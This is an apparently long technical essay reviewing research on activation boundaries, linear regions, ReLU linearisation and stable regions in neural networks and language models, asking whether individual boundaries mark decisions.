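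Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define the density of boundaries as an average over small random noise added to all the biases. In their view, this average can be more meaningful than a count at one exact setting of the weights. The noise blurs each boundary into a band. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the boundary of ReLU(x − 1), at x = 1, spreads into a bell curve that lies mostly between 0.8 and 1.2.

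They prove that this density, averaged over the data, sets an upper limit on the function's total variation there, which measures how much its output changes. A function with few boundaries near the data is therefore fairly flat there, though a function with many can be flat too.

The blurred density still does not account for how much the slope changes at a boundary, and it depends on how a neuron is scaled. The functions 3 ReLU(x − 1) and 0.03 ReLU(100x − 100) are identical, but the same noise moves the boundary by about 0.1 in the first and about 0.001 in the second. At x = 1.1, the density is about 2.4 for the first and essentially zero for the second.

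### Boundaries that move during training

Humayun and colleagues used density to study grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new inputs long after it has fitted its training data. They found that robustness can also be delayed. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps, it was almost as accurate on adversarial examples as on ordinary test images.

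To measure density around an input, they usually picked 25 random perpendicular directions, took a point 0.005 away on each side, and counted the neurons that were on at some of the 50 points and off at others. In many networks, the density near the data fell at first, rose until the network had fitted its training examples, then fell again. During this second fall, exact maps of two-dimensional slices showed boundaries gathering around the class boundary and leaving large regions without boundaries around the training points. The gradient was also largest near the class boundary.

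Vaintrob explains this by analogy with a trampoline that has small magnets glued to it, some facing up and some down, with those facing the same way tending to lie together. When a large magnet underneath turns on, each small magnet first makes its own bump or dent. As the tension spreads out, these merge into flat plateaus with sharp curves only at their edges. His point is that a smooth surface with no activation boundaries would show the same sequence, curving first near the examples and then between the classes. He doesn't claim that networks obey the same equations.

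Humayun and colleagues largely agree about where the boundaries end up. A classifier's scores have to change quickly between classes, so an efficient approximation puts its linear pieces there. They say they can't explain why the boundaries move there so late in training. The move also doesn't happen in every network. Batch normalisation pulls boundaries towards the training data, and in a ResNet18 trained with it on the full ImageNet collection of photographs, the density of boundaries near the data kept rising.

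In their animation of a training run, the network kept switching between arrangements of regions even during the final phase. Boundaries continued to accumulate near the class boundary, so their concentration there was more stable than the arrangement of individual boundaries.

### A graded measure in place of a count

If boundaries are only a rough way of measuring curvature, it would be better to measure the nonlinearity directly. Vaintrob's preferred way of doing this is the linear mapping number, which Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, define for any network, smooth or not:

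1. Join every pair of inputs in a sample by a straight line and run the network at 21 evenly spaced points along each line.
2. Compute r², the squared correlation between each output and the position along the line, and average it over the outputs. It is 1 if the output follows a sloping straight line and 0 if it follows a symmetric parabola.
3. Put these averages in a matrix, with 1s on the diagonal. Compute its eigenvalues and divide their absolute values by their sum, which gives numbers pᵢ that add up to one.
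4. The linear mapping number is 2ˢ, where S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The linear mapping number is exactly c if the inputs form c equal groups, with r² = 1 within groups and 0 between them. Otherwise it is usually a fraction. For f(x) = 2x + 3 ReLU(x − 1) and the inputs 0 and 2, r² is about 0.96 and the linear mapping number is about 1.1. If ten neurons replace the original one and divide its bend among them at different points, the path between the inputs crosses 11 activation regions instead of 2, but the linear mapping number stays at about 1.1.

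However, r² ignores the size of a departure from a straight line. An output that stays at 1 apart from a symmetric bump has r² = 0 whether the bump's height is 0.0001 or 100.

Liu and colleagues trained small networks with a smooth activation function on three tasks: addition modulo 31, combining permutations, and bitwise XOR on five-digit binary numbers. In each case, the linear mapping number fell steadily from when the network had memorised its training data to when it generalised. This number had a simpler relationship to the test loss than the size of the weights did.

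On the XOR task, the number later rose and fell again, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network used three or four separate mappings for each of the five digits, depending on whether it treated the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, but they left this for later work to check. If they are right, a network without activation boundaries can still have a nearly whole number of distinct modes, and the discreteness comes from how it groups its inputs.

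### Smooth activation functions

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, show how the on/off pattern itself becomes graded. A ReLU compares two affine functions, 0 and z, and returns the larger. They treat this as a guess about which of the two applies and replace the guess with a probability,

p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

Averaging the two functions with these probabilities gives p·z, a smooth function known as SiLU.

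| Pre-activation z | On/off entry | Graded entry p | ReLU output | SiLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | 0 | 0.49975 | 0 | −0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.50025 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.00000 | 50 | 50 |

The graded entries put 0.001 close to −0.001 and far from 50, which matches the outputs better than on/off codes do. Balestriero and Baraniuk object that on/off codes contain no information about how confident the selection is.

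They also add an adjustable sharpness η, replacing p with the probability computed from ηz. At η = 0 the unit is linear and returns z/2. As η grows, it approaches a ReLU. A smooth network can therefore make a very sharp transition, so smoothness alone doesn't rule out behaviour that looks like a choice.

A trained ReLU network has no unique smooth version. For example, 3 ReLU(x − 1) and 0.03 ReLU(100x − 100) are the same function, but if we replace ReLU with SiLU, the output at x = 1.1 falls from 0.3 to about 0.16 in the first and stays at about 0.3 in the second. Training a smooth network from the start is therefore a safer way to test whether a result depends on sharp corners than replacing the activation after training.

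Humayun and colleagues used GELU, another smooth activation function, in a small fully connected network and in a transformer that learned modular addition. They counted sign changes in the pre-activation, as they had for ReLU, and saw similar training dynamics. The late fall in density near the data therefore doesn't depend on the corners that define activation boundaries.

### Retraining from another seed

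One way to test whether a single boundary reflects something about the task is to retrain the network from different random weights or with a smooth activation function. If the boundary does, a similar change of slope should appear in the same place. The order and scale of the neurons are arbitrary, so we should compare the networks' gradients at the same inputs instead of looking for the same neuron.

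The corner at x = 1.9 in Drawing 2 isn't reproducible. Between x = 1.8 and x = 2.0, the slope changes by −0.77 in that drawing, by 0 in the other and by about −0.19 in the true sine curve. The overall turn is reproducible, since the slope changes by about −1.9 in all three between x = 0.4 and x = 2.8.

Some corners should recur across networks that approximate the same function. If the target function is 2x + 3 ReLU(x − 1), any network that fits it closely must go from slope 2 to slope 5 near x = 1. One network may do this with a single neuron and another with ten, but the slope change of 3 and its location recur in both.

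The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it counts against individual boundaries marking decisions. Patel and Montúfar note that regions hardly change during training in the kernel regime, where a very wide network's weights stay close to their starting values. Boundaries therefore stay roughly where the random seed put them, and another seed should give different ones. In networks that learn new features, the boundaries move considerably, and some studies they cite found solutions with only a few linear regions. Boundaries in those networks are more likely to recur across seeds, because there are fewer ways to fit the data with only a few linear pieces.

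The data can determine where a corner lies. Suppose the training points are (−2, 2), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The only continuous function with two straight pieces that passes through all four is |x|, so every network that finds this solution must bend at zero. A network that uses more pieces can bend elsewhere between −1 and 1, and the noise argument applies to it again.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons across five language models trained from different random seeds. It correlated the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens and found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, such as switching off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens.

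This is some evidence that a minority of switches recur, but it isn't a direct test. Two neurons can have highly correlated activations and still cross zero at different inputs, and GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function rather than ReLU. The other neurons may also contain shared information in different combinations, which comparing single neurons would miss. Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Humayun and colleagues matched individual boundaries across seeds and compared their bends.

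A boundary that isn't reproducible across networks fails this test, but it can still matter to the network that has it. If two networks answer an unusual input differently, a boundary that exists in only one of them might be the reason. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence that the boundary doesn't reflect a fact about the data, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't rely on it.

### Replies from defenders of regions

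Vaintrob directs some of his criticism at tropical geometry, and its defenders replied in the comments. One pointed out that any ReLU network can be written as g − h, where g and h are convex and piecewise linear. These functions are much easier to analyse because each is the maximum of several affine functions. The commenter acknowledged that the decomposition isn't unique. This matters for interpreting boundaries, because adding |x| to both g and h creates a corner at zero in each without changing the network's function.

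David Holmes suggested that some ideas from tropical geometry might be relevant simply because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Vaintrob answered that piecewise linearity is an incidental feature of early methods, and that the most efficient activation functions for most problems tend not to be ReLUs. He also doubted that a theory built on exact combinatorial quantities could be applied to approximate ones, saying that an algebraic geometer has little use for a polynomial whose degree is "approximately 5".

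The first commenter replied that piecewise linear functions are natural objects because they arise as solutions to various optimisation problems. I find this the most persuasive of the replies. If training favours a solution with few pieces, as in the |x| example, its corners are part of the solution, not just errors in approximating something smoother. The thread doesn't settle the empirical question of how often large networks find such solutions.

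The same commenter said that algebraic geometry does contain important approximate results and proposed studying probability distributions over piecewise linear functions. Holmes thought the difficulty might be an interesting challenge.

Vaintrob said he would reconsider if tropical geometry produced a nontrivial prediction about networks. The disagreement is mostly about which mathematics will be useful. The commenter agreed that a probabilistic view of ReLUs is probably important, and nobody in the thread argued that a single boundary marks a decision.

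Another reply is that the alignment of boundaries with classes is itself a kind of structure. Randomly placed boundaries wouldn't cluster around the class boundary, and untrained networks have no learned classes for boundaries to line up with. Vaintrob accepts a version of this. He cites neural collapse, in which a trained classifier gives all members of a class nearly the same internal representation. He treats this as piecewise linear behaviour on a much larger scale than single regions. He also discusses a study that used summary statistics of neurons' signs in a Llama language model to separate toxic inputs from harmless ones. He tentatively suggests that the statistics measure curvature, but they clearly contain useful information whether or not that is right.

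I think this reply shows that boundaries are not just noise. It doesn't show that any individual boundary marks a decision, because the alignment is a property of the whole collection. If a thousand small bends near a class boundary together make the scores change quickly, moving or removing one will usually make little difference, and another seed can produce the same transition with a different thousand, so the best candidate for a decision there is the transition as a whole.

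## Testing a boundary by removing the switch

If a neuron's activation boundary marks a decision, the network should do worse once the neuron can no longer switch there. Researchers can test this by replacing the neuron's ReLU with a function that has no switch and measuring the change in accuracy or loss. The result reflects everything the rest of the network does with the neuron's output, unlike the size of a bend or a count of boundaries.

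The test is most informative when removing the switch changes nothing. The network then doesn't depend on the switch for the tested inputs, so there is little reason to call the switch a decision. If the network does worse, the switch was useful, but it may only have helped approximate a curve, like the switches in Aytekin's parabola network.

### What to put in place of the ReLU

There are four common replacements, and they answer different questions:

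- Fixing the neuron on replaces ReLU(z) with z, which changes the neuron's output only when z is negative.
- Fixing it off replaces ReLU(z) with 0, which changes the output only when z is positive.
- An affine fit replaces ReLU(z) with αz + β, where α and β minimise the average squared error over the data.
- A layer fit replaces a whole layer with one affine map from its inputs to its outputs.

The function f(x) = 2x + 3 ReLU(x − 1) shows how much the first three can differ. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in f for inputs spread evenly over each of four ranges.

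| Inputs | Neuron is on for | Fixed on | Fixed off | Affine fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | all inputs | 0 | 6.24 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 2.8 | 90% | 0.11 | 2.96 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 2 | 50% | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| −0.8 to 1.2 | 10% | 2.96 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The neuron never switches for inputs from 2 to 4, so its boundary can't matter there. Forcing it off still causes the largest error in the table, because this deletes the neuron's linear contribution. Pruning experiments, which delete neurons, are therefore a poor test of whether switches matter.

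For inputs from 0 to 2, fixing the neuron on or off gives an error of 1.22. The affine fit αz + β turns f into the line 3.5x − 0.75 and gives an error of only 0.43. Both ways of fixing the neuron are special cases of αz + β, so the affine fit can never do worse on the data used to fit it. It is the fairest test of a single boundary because it removes the switch and changes as little else as possible.

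Replacing the switch without retraining tests whether the existing network depends on it, while retraining afterward tests whether a network can learn the task without it. Retraining also makes some of the replacements more alike. Later weights and biases can rescale and shift the output of a neuron fixed on to match the affine fit, but they can't do this for a neuron fixed off, which always outputs 0.

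Keeping every neuron on removes all the switches at once. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) uses this as a check on a network 1,024 units wide. In the trained network, 2,000 test inputs fall into about 1,988 different activation regions, and the Jacobian varies considerably between inputs. When every pre-activation is positive, all the inputs fall into one region and the Jacobian is constant apart from rounding error.

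### Image classifiers with few ReLUs left

Much of the evidence comes from work on private inference, in which a server runs a network on a client's encrypted data without decrypting it. Weighted sums are fairly quick to compute this way, but ReLUs are not. *Learning to Linearize Deep Neural Networks for Secure and Efficient Private Inference* (Kundu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) puts the delay from one ReLU at about 343 times that from one multiplication and addition. Researchers in this field therefore have a practical reason to find out how many ReLUs they can remove from a network.

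Two earlier papers removed some ReLUs for other reasons. *EraseReLU* (2017) deletes the last ReLU in each module of an image classifier. This made training easier and could improve the results, but the paper treats the ReLUs in the middle of a module as essential. *Building a Regular Decision Boundary with Deep Networks* (2017) applies ReLU to only some channels of each layer and leaves the rest linear. It points out that a deep enough network of this kind can reproduce an ordinary one, so the number of switches a layer needs depends on the network's depth.

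Jha, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) asked in *DeepReDuce* which ReLUs matter most. They divided a ResNet-18 into its first convolution and four later stages, kept the ReLUs in only one part at a time, and trained each network from scratch on CIFAR-100.

| Where the ReLUs are | Number of ReLUs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 18.5% |
| First convolution | 66,000 | 46.2% |
| Stage 1 | 262,000 | 61.9% |
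| Stage 2 | 131,000 | 67.6% |
| Stage 3 | 66,000 | 67.4% |
| Stage 4 | 33,000 | 58.9% |
| Everywhere | 557,000 | 74.5% |

Accuracy is only 18.5 percent without any ReLUs, but keeping just those in stage 3, about 12 percent of the total, closes 87 percent of the accuracy gap between having none and having all of them. Position also matters, because the first convolution has the same number of ReLUs as stage 3, yet a network that keeps only those is 21 points less accurate than one that keeps only stage 3's. Removing the ReLUs from both the first convolution and stage 1 leaves 229,000 and lowers accuracy by just 1.3 points from that of the full network.

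Jha and colleagues removed whole layers of ReLUs at a time. Cho, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Network Linearization for Efficient Private Inference*, select them one by one. They replace each ReLU with

c·ReLU(z) + (1 − c)·z,

which is an ordinary ReLU when c = 1 and a neuron fixed on when c = 0. Every c starts at 1. They train these numbers together with the weights, adding a penalty that pushes each c towards 0, until few enough ReLUs remain. Then they round each c to 0 or 1 and train the weights again. Kundu and colleagues instead set a number of ReLUs for each layer in advance. Within a layer, they keep the ReLUs at the positions where the outputs of the reduced and full networks differ most.

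All three groups tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Cho and colleagues count about 492,000 ReLUs in the full network because they leave out those in the first convolution.

| | All ReLUs | About 50,000 | About 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | 74.5% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Cho and colleagues | 77.0% | 73.8% | 70.1% |
| Kundu and colleagues | 78.1% | 75.3% | 70.6% |

With the best methods, a network can lose about 90 percent of its switches and around three points of accuracy. With 150,000 ReLUs, Kundu and colleagues' network reached 78.3 percent accuracy, slightly above the full network. The comparison somewhat favours the reduced networks, because all three groups also trained them to imitate the full network's outputs (distillation). Jha and colleagues also made the layers narrower to reach these low ReLU counts.

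The ReLUs that remain are mostly in later layers. With budgets of 100,000 or more, Cho and colleagues' method kept most of the ReLUs in layers 13 to 16 and removed most of those in layers 1 to 4. Kundu and colleagues found that the later layers' ReLUs were generally the most important, even though those layers could lose the largest share of their weights. They also found that keeping a random quarter of the ReLUs in every layer gave accuracy almost six points lower than their own allocation did.

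Cho and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the preference for later layers. It concerns a fully connected network with two hidden layers, the second of width d, in which x neurons in the first layer and y in the second keep their ReLUs. If the other neurons are fixed on, the network can memorise arbitrary labels for at most x(d + y) + y + 2 examples. If they are removed, the limit is 2xy + y + 2. When 10,000 ReLUs are kept across layers of width 50,000 and 5,000, the first limit is highest with about 7,500 ReLUs in the first layer and 2,500 in the second. That is 15 percent of the first layer's neurons and 50 percent of the second's.

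For this allocation, the limit is about 56 million examples if the remaining neurons are fixed on and 38 million if they are deleted. The experiments show a difference in the same direction. A version of Cho and colleagues' method that fixes neurons off did much worse with fewer than 50,000 ReLUs. But the formulas are only upper limits, and the proof doesn't cover convolutional networks such as ResNet-18.

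### Retraining and the original network

These experiments show that a network can learn to classify the images with few switches. The original network may still have used the switches it lost, since its weights changed as they disappeared. When Cho and colleagues set the penalty on c too high, ReLUs vanished quickly and accuracy collapsed. With a lower penalty, the weights had time to adapt and accuracy held up. The original network probably depended on many of those switches, and retraining made up for their loss.

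Cho and colleagues also started from random weights instead of a trained network. The results were nearly as good, so most of the remaining accuracy doesn't depend on preserving the function the original network had learned.

Jha and colleagues found that how a network arrives at its ReLUs can matter as much as how many it has. When they removed the ReLUs between two linear layers, they could merge those layers into one. A network shrunk this way to eight convolution layers and 28,700 ReLUs reached 68.5 percent accuracy, while a network that started with eight layers and had 30,700 ReLUs reached 66.2 percent. Both were trained with distillation. The extra layers apparently helped the first network learn, even though its final version didn't need them.

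### Removing boundaries without retraining

Plate and colleagues test something closer to the original network, because their region-reduction method involves no retraining. They run a sample of inputs through the network and look for neurons that are in the same state at least 90 percent of the time. They shift each such neuron's bias until it stays in one state across the whole sample, provided the shift is no more than 30 percent of the range of its pre-activations. They then adjust the next layer's biases to cancel the average change. For a neuron that ends up always on, this is equivalent to replacing ReLU(z) with z plus a constant, so the method lies between fixing a neuron on and fitting an affine function.

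They also merge two neurons in a layer if their outputs rise and fall almost in proportion and their states differ on less than 5 percent of the sample. To do this, they keep one neuron and increase its outgoing weights so that it replaces both.

One of their tests uses networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons each, trained on a standard two-input function with several peaks and valleys. They compare region reduction with retraining, in which a "student" network with 20 percent fewer neurons is trained from scratch to imitate the original. R² measures how well each network fits new data, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last column gives the average time a solver took to find the network's minimum, with bounds on the pre-activations computed the same way in each case.

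| Network | Linear regions | R² | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 0.9997 | 49 s |
| Region-reduced | 5,670 | 0.9875 | 20 s |
| Retrained student | 4,321 | 0.9994 | 6 s |

Removing 16 percent of the regions without retraining noticeably reduced accuracy, although most of the loss came from individual networks for which the settings were too permissive. The student had 36 percent fewer regions than the original and was almost as accurate. Retraining can therefore make boundaries look much more dispensable than they are in the existing network. The student also has an entirely new set of boundaries, so we can't infer from its accuracy which of the original's boundaries were unnecessary.

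Region reduction worked better on some networks that model chemical processes. The largest ones for biomass gasification had eight hidden layers of 30 neurons. Plate and colleagues trained five of these without a penalty on large weights, and the solver could not finish any of them within two hours. After region reduction, it solved all five in an average of about 154 seconds, including the time for the reduction. The average prediction error doubled, but only from 0.0011 to 0.0022.

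A more drastic approach makes whole groups of regions share an affine function. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained on handwritten digits kept much of their performance when their linear regions were clustered. This agrees with Zhang and Wu's finding that nearby regions have similar gradients, and suggests that many differences between regions don't matter for the task.

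### Linear maps in transformer layers

Each layer of a transformer contains a two-layer network, usually called the MLP, that processes each token separately. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP at a time with the affine map that best fitted its outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Without retraining the language model, he then measured how much its perplexity rose on other text.

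| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

A 1.6 percent increase raises GPT-2 Medium's perplexity from 34.8 to about 35.4, and a 513 percent increase raises Pythia-2.8B's from 17.7 to about 109. The layer whose replacement raises perplexity most is the first in Pythia-2.8B and the last in GPT-2 Medium, but the table omits GPT-2 Medium's first layer, which Balogh elsewhere calls catastrophic to replace. He tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models, so the true range across their layers may be wider.

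The first layer matters less in GPT-2 Large, where replacing it raises perplexity by only 1.8 percent. Balogh suspects the difference comes from how the two families arrange their components and encode token positions, but he didn't test this separately. Either way, results from one family of models don't reliably apply to another.

A linear replacement may do little harm because the MLP's output is nearly linear in its input, or because the MLP contributes so little to the layer that even a bad approximation does no harm. Balogh raises the second possibility, since a transformer adds the MLP's output to its input, which may be much larger. Deleting the MLP would help distinguish the two explanations. If deletion also does little harm, the result of the linear replacement gives little evidence about the nonlinearity.

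If the MLPs made discrete choices, we might expect some regions of activation space to need the nonlinearity consistently and others not to need it. Balogh found no clear regions of this kind after sorting 15,000 tokens into 20 clusters by their activations at each of three layers of GPT-2 Medium (early, middle and late). In all 60 clusters, the drop in performance from the linear replacement varied far more between tokens than its average differed from zero.

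The token itself was also a poor guide to whether the nonlinearity mattered. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the middle layer's nonlinearity seemed important and looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 he found, only 47 still met his threshold, and for 40 the linear replacement now gave better predictions than the MLP. A simple classifier that used the whole activation predicted which tokens needed the MLP only slightly better than chance. It could still send 25 to 56 percent of tokens through the linear replacement while making predictions less than 1 percent worse, because most tokens hardly needed the MLP.

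In another paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) studies GPT-2 Small and comes much closer to the decision view, concluding that the boundaries implement binary decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing. The paper describes seven neurons that are on by default and one "exception handler" in the last layer. The exception handler and the default neurons are 93 to 98 percent mutually exclusive. On/off states predicted with 79.2 percent accuracy whether a token needed nonlinear processing, and the neurons' full values did no better, at 78.8 percent.

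This claim is more specific than most versions of the path reading, and others can test it on particular neurons. But the accuracy figures show only that the on/off states carry information about a token, which could also be true if the computation were graded. A thermometer reading rounded to "fever" or "no fever" might predict who needs a doctor as well as the exact temperature does, even though temperature varies continuously. A stronger test would linearise the exception handler alone and check whether the model gets worse on the tokens for which it is on.

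**Smooth activations.** GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, a smooth function, so they have no activation boundaries in the strict sense. Balogh's experiments measure how much nonlinearity in general contributes to performance, so a smooth curve could explain a drop after linear replacement as well as a sharp switch could. But when performance drops little, the result counts against both sharp and smooth decisions, because an affine map cannot implement either.

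Balogh also replaced several MLPs in GPT-2 Medium and trained the rest of the model. With five middle layers replaced, perplexity on Wikipedia text returned to its original level. In a longer run with four layers replaced, perplexity rose from 23.0 to 27.1, then fell with further training to 20.6, about 10 percent lower than the original. Balogh infers that the nonlinear MLPs in these layers were harmful.

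His control experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Training on Wikipedia text improves a model's predictions of such text even if its MLPs stay in place. An unmodified model given the same amount of training as the final version improved by 14.8 percent, while the model with four linear layers improved by 13.5 percent. Only a mixed version, which combines the linear maps with the original MLPs, did better than the control, at 17.3 percent. The four nonlinear MLPs therefore seem only slightly useful for this kind of text. On passages from novels, the retrained linear model was 39 percent worse than the original, and Balogh attributes this to the specialised training data.

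### Rare inputs and combined removals

Balogh's averages hide a large effect on a few tokens. In the middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, the linear replacement raised the loss by only 0.003 for the median token, but by at least 0.45 for the worst-affected 5 percent, enough to cut the probability of the correct next token by more than a third. If an MLP makes something like a decision, it could do so for exactly these tokens, and the average increase in loss would barely reflect it.

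The choice of test inputs matters for the same reason. Sarkar, Kundu and Beerel (2024), in *Linearizing Models for Efficient yet Robust Private Inference*, trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images correctly even after an attacker had altered them. They then cut its ReLUs from 557,000 to 150,000 and retrained it. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on ordinary images and rose by 0.9 on images with noise, blur or bad weather, but it fell by 4.1 on attacked images. Tests on ordinary images alone would have made the removed ReLUs look unnecessary. The larger drop under attack may be partly because Sarkar and colleagues used only ordinary images to select which ReLUs to keep, and tuned the training to protect accuracy on those images.

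Plate and colleagues encountered a different kind of hidden failure: after region reduction, two of their design problems had no solution. One of their networks predicts how the output of a chemical process divides among many products, and the shares must add up to one. They think the network slightly overestimated some shares, which left no valid value for the last one. The network's average error was small, but the surrounding calculation was sensitive to it.

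Testing one switch at a time can be misleading when neurons compensate for one another. If two neurons do much the same thing, removing either switch may have little effect, even though removing both would hurt performance. Jha and colleagues suggest that something similar happens during retraining, with the remaining ReLUs "picking up the slack" as others are removed. Conversely, if two neurons nearly cancel, each may look vital even though the network would do almost as well without the pair.

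Balogh's results suggest that such interactions are large in language models. Replacing any one of the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity by roughly 2 percent. If these increases compounded, replacing 12 of these layers together would raise it by around 30 percent. Doing so without retraining raised it by 246 percent. One possible reason is that later layers normally make up for errors in earlier ones. Another is that each affine map is fitted to the activations of the original model, and becomes less accurate when the layers before it have changed.

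The best way to test a particular boundary in an existing network is therefore to replace the neuron's ReLU with an affine function fitted to inputs from both sides of the boundary, without retraining the network. Recording the change in output for each input makes a large effect on a few of them visible. Repeating the test while also linearising neurons with similar or opposite effects can show whether the first result depended on compensation.

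## Larger regions with sharp transitions in language models

Removing one neuron's switch often does little because other neurons compensate. A network could still make something like a choice if many neurons together kept the output nearly constant over a large set of activations but changed it quickly at the edge. Several groups have looked for such edges in the residual stream of language models. The residual stream is the vector that a transformer keeps for each token and to which every layer adds its output. A stable region is a large set of these vectors over which the model's output hardly changes, bordered by a zone where it changes quickly.

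### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran two prompts through a model and recorded the activations A and B after the first layer, at the last token. They then ran the first prompt again, replaced A with the mixture A + α(B − A), and let the remaining layers finish. Writing F for those layers, they measured

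d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|

at 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. They took the output after the last layer, before the model turns it into scores for the next token, and divided each curve by d(1) so that it ends at 1.

One dissimilar pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and the same words with "in" in place of "very", which it continues with "a". In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the output changed little at first, then sharply, then little again, as it did for two other dissimilar pairs. For three pairs with similar meanings, such as prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. In the dissimilar pairs, the gap between the scores of the two predicted words followed roughly the same curve as d(α), so the jump reflects a change in what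 the model predicts.

Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one. The curves support the first conclusion better than the second. Dividing by d(1) hides how far the output moved in total, so a straight line could mean a tiny change within one region or a large, steady change with no regions. We need the size of d(1) to tell these apart.

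They then tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, and recorded the steepest slope of each curve, which is 1 for a straight line. The median of these slopes rose with model size in both families. It also rose during training in the two OLMo models, and levelled off earlier in the smaller one. With random initial weights, the curves were nearly straight, so stable regions, unlike activation regions, appear only with training.

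For these unrelated pairs, at the far end of the path (α = 1), the model processes the second passage's activation in the context of the first passage, a combination that no text would produce. The hand-written pairs don't have this problem because they differ only in their last word.

The link with meaning is also weaker than it looks. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs of prompts whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, and pairs above 10 had different last tokens. One low-slope pair ends in "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which have little in common except the word "the". After a single layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly its own token, so the regions may follow the identity of the last token more than the meaning of the prompt. Token identity doesn't fully explain the regions, since "mist" and "dust" are different tokens and gave a nearly straight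 line. In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs also differed less. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

To compare stable regions with the polytopes of Black and colleagues, researchers counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between the two ends of a path. This layer has 4,864 gates, each of which scales another unit's output. Typically hundreds or thousands changed sign, while the output seemed to make only one jump. The path crosses even more polytope boundaries than this, because the count excludes the other 23 layers and any gate that switched and then switched back. Nearly all of these crossings must therefore lie inside a stable region or occur together with many others at the same edge.

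### How steep is steep enough?

A usable criterion has to compare the edge with its surroundings, because any slope looks large or small depending on the units. Take a path between activations from two real inputs. Call the distance the output moves per unit of path its speed. Pick a zone in the middle and compute

relative steepness = average speed in the zone / the higher of the average speeds on its two sides.

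Suppose a zone covers 10 percent of the path and contains 80 percent of the output's movement, with the rest split equally between the two sides. The speed is 0.8/0.1 = 8 in the zone and 0.1/0.45 ≈ 0.22 on either side, so the relative steepness is 36. An output that changes at a constant rate has a relative steepness of 1. Any cut-off is a convention, but a ratio of 36, unlike one of 1.5, describes a transition between two nearly constant outputs.

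The endpoints have to come from real inputs because steepness depends on the scale at which we measure it. A path that starts and ends inside the zone would have a relative steepness near 1, however sharp the transition is at a larger scale. The edge separates two groups only if few real inputs fall inside the zone.

A single activation boundary can't meet this criterion in a ReLU network. For example, the slope of f(x) = 2x + 3 ReLU(x − 1) rises from 2 to 5 at x = 1 and stays at 5, so no zone is steeper than the regions on both sides of it. A path has to cross at least two boundaries to go from flat to steep and back to flat, as in the ramp that imitates a step.

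Speed is a better basis for the criterion than d(α), which measures only the output's distance from its starting point. If the output circled that point at a constant distance, d(α) would look flat even though the output was moving. The 50 measurements can't distinguish a transition narrower than about 2 percent of the path from a true jump, but the layers are continuous, so every edge has some width.

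### Plateaus in GPT-2 and in newer models

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, had already found similar flat stretches by a different method. They took an activation from an early layer of GPT-2 Small and rotated it towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. There was no plateau when they started from an activation drawn at random instead of one produced by text.

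They were looking for signs of error correction, which theory predicts a model needs to suppress interference between overlapping features. But a plateau in random directions may have a simpler explanation. After a 40-degree rotation, the activation keeps 77 percent of its original component. The added part is 64 percent as long as the activation, but if it spreads evenly over GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, its component along any one direction that a later layer might read is only about 2 percent of the activation's length. A commenter argued that the same results should appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions, even without interference between them. Heimersheim replied that explaining the results still required some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind the theory describes. The report warns that the first experiment may show only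 that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations.

A second finding from the same report is now less certain. Rotating one real activation towards another seemed to end the plateau sooner than rotating it towards a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better random baseline, and Heimersheim then wrote that it might largely explain the difference.

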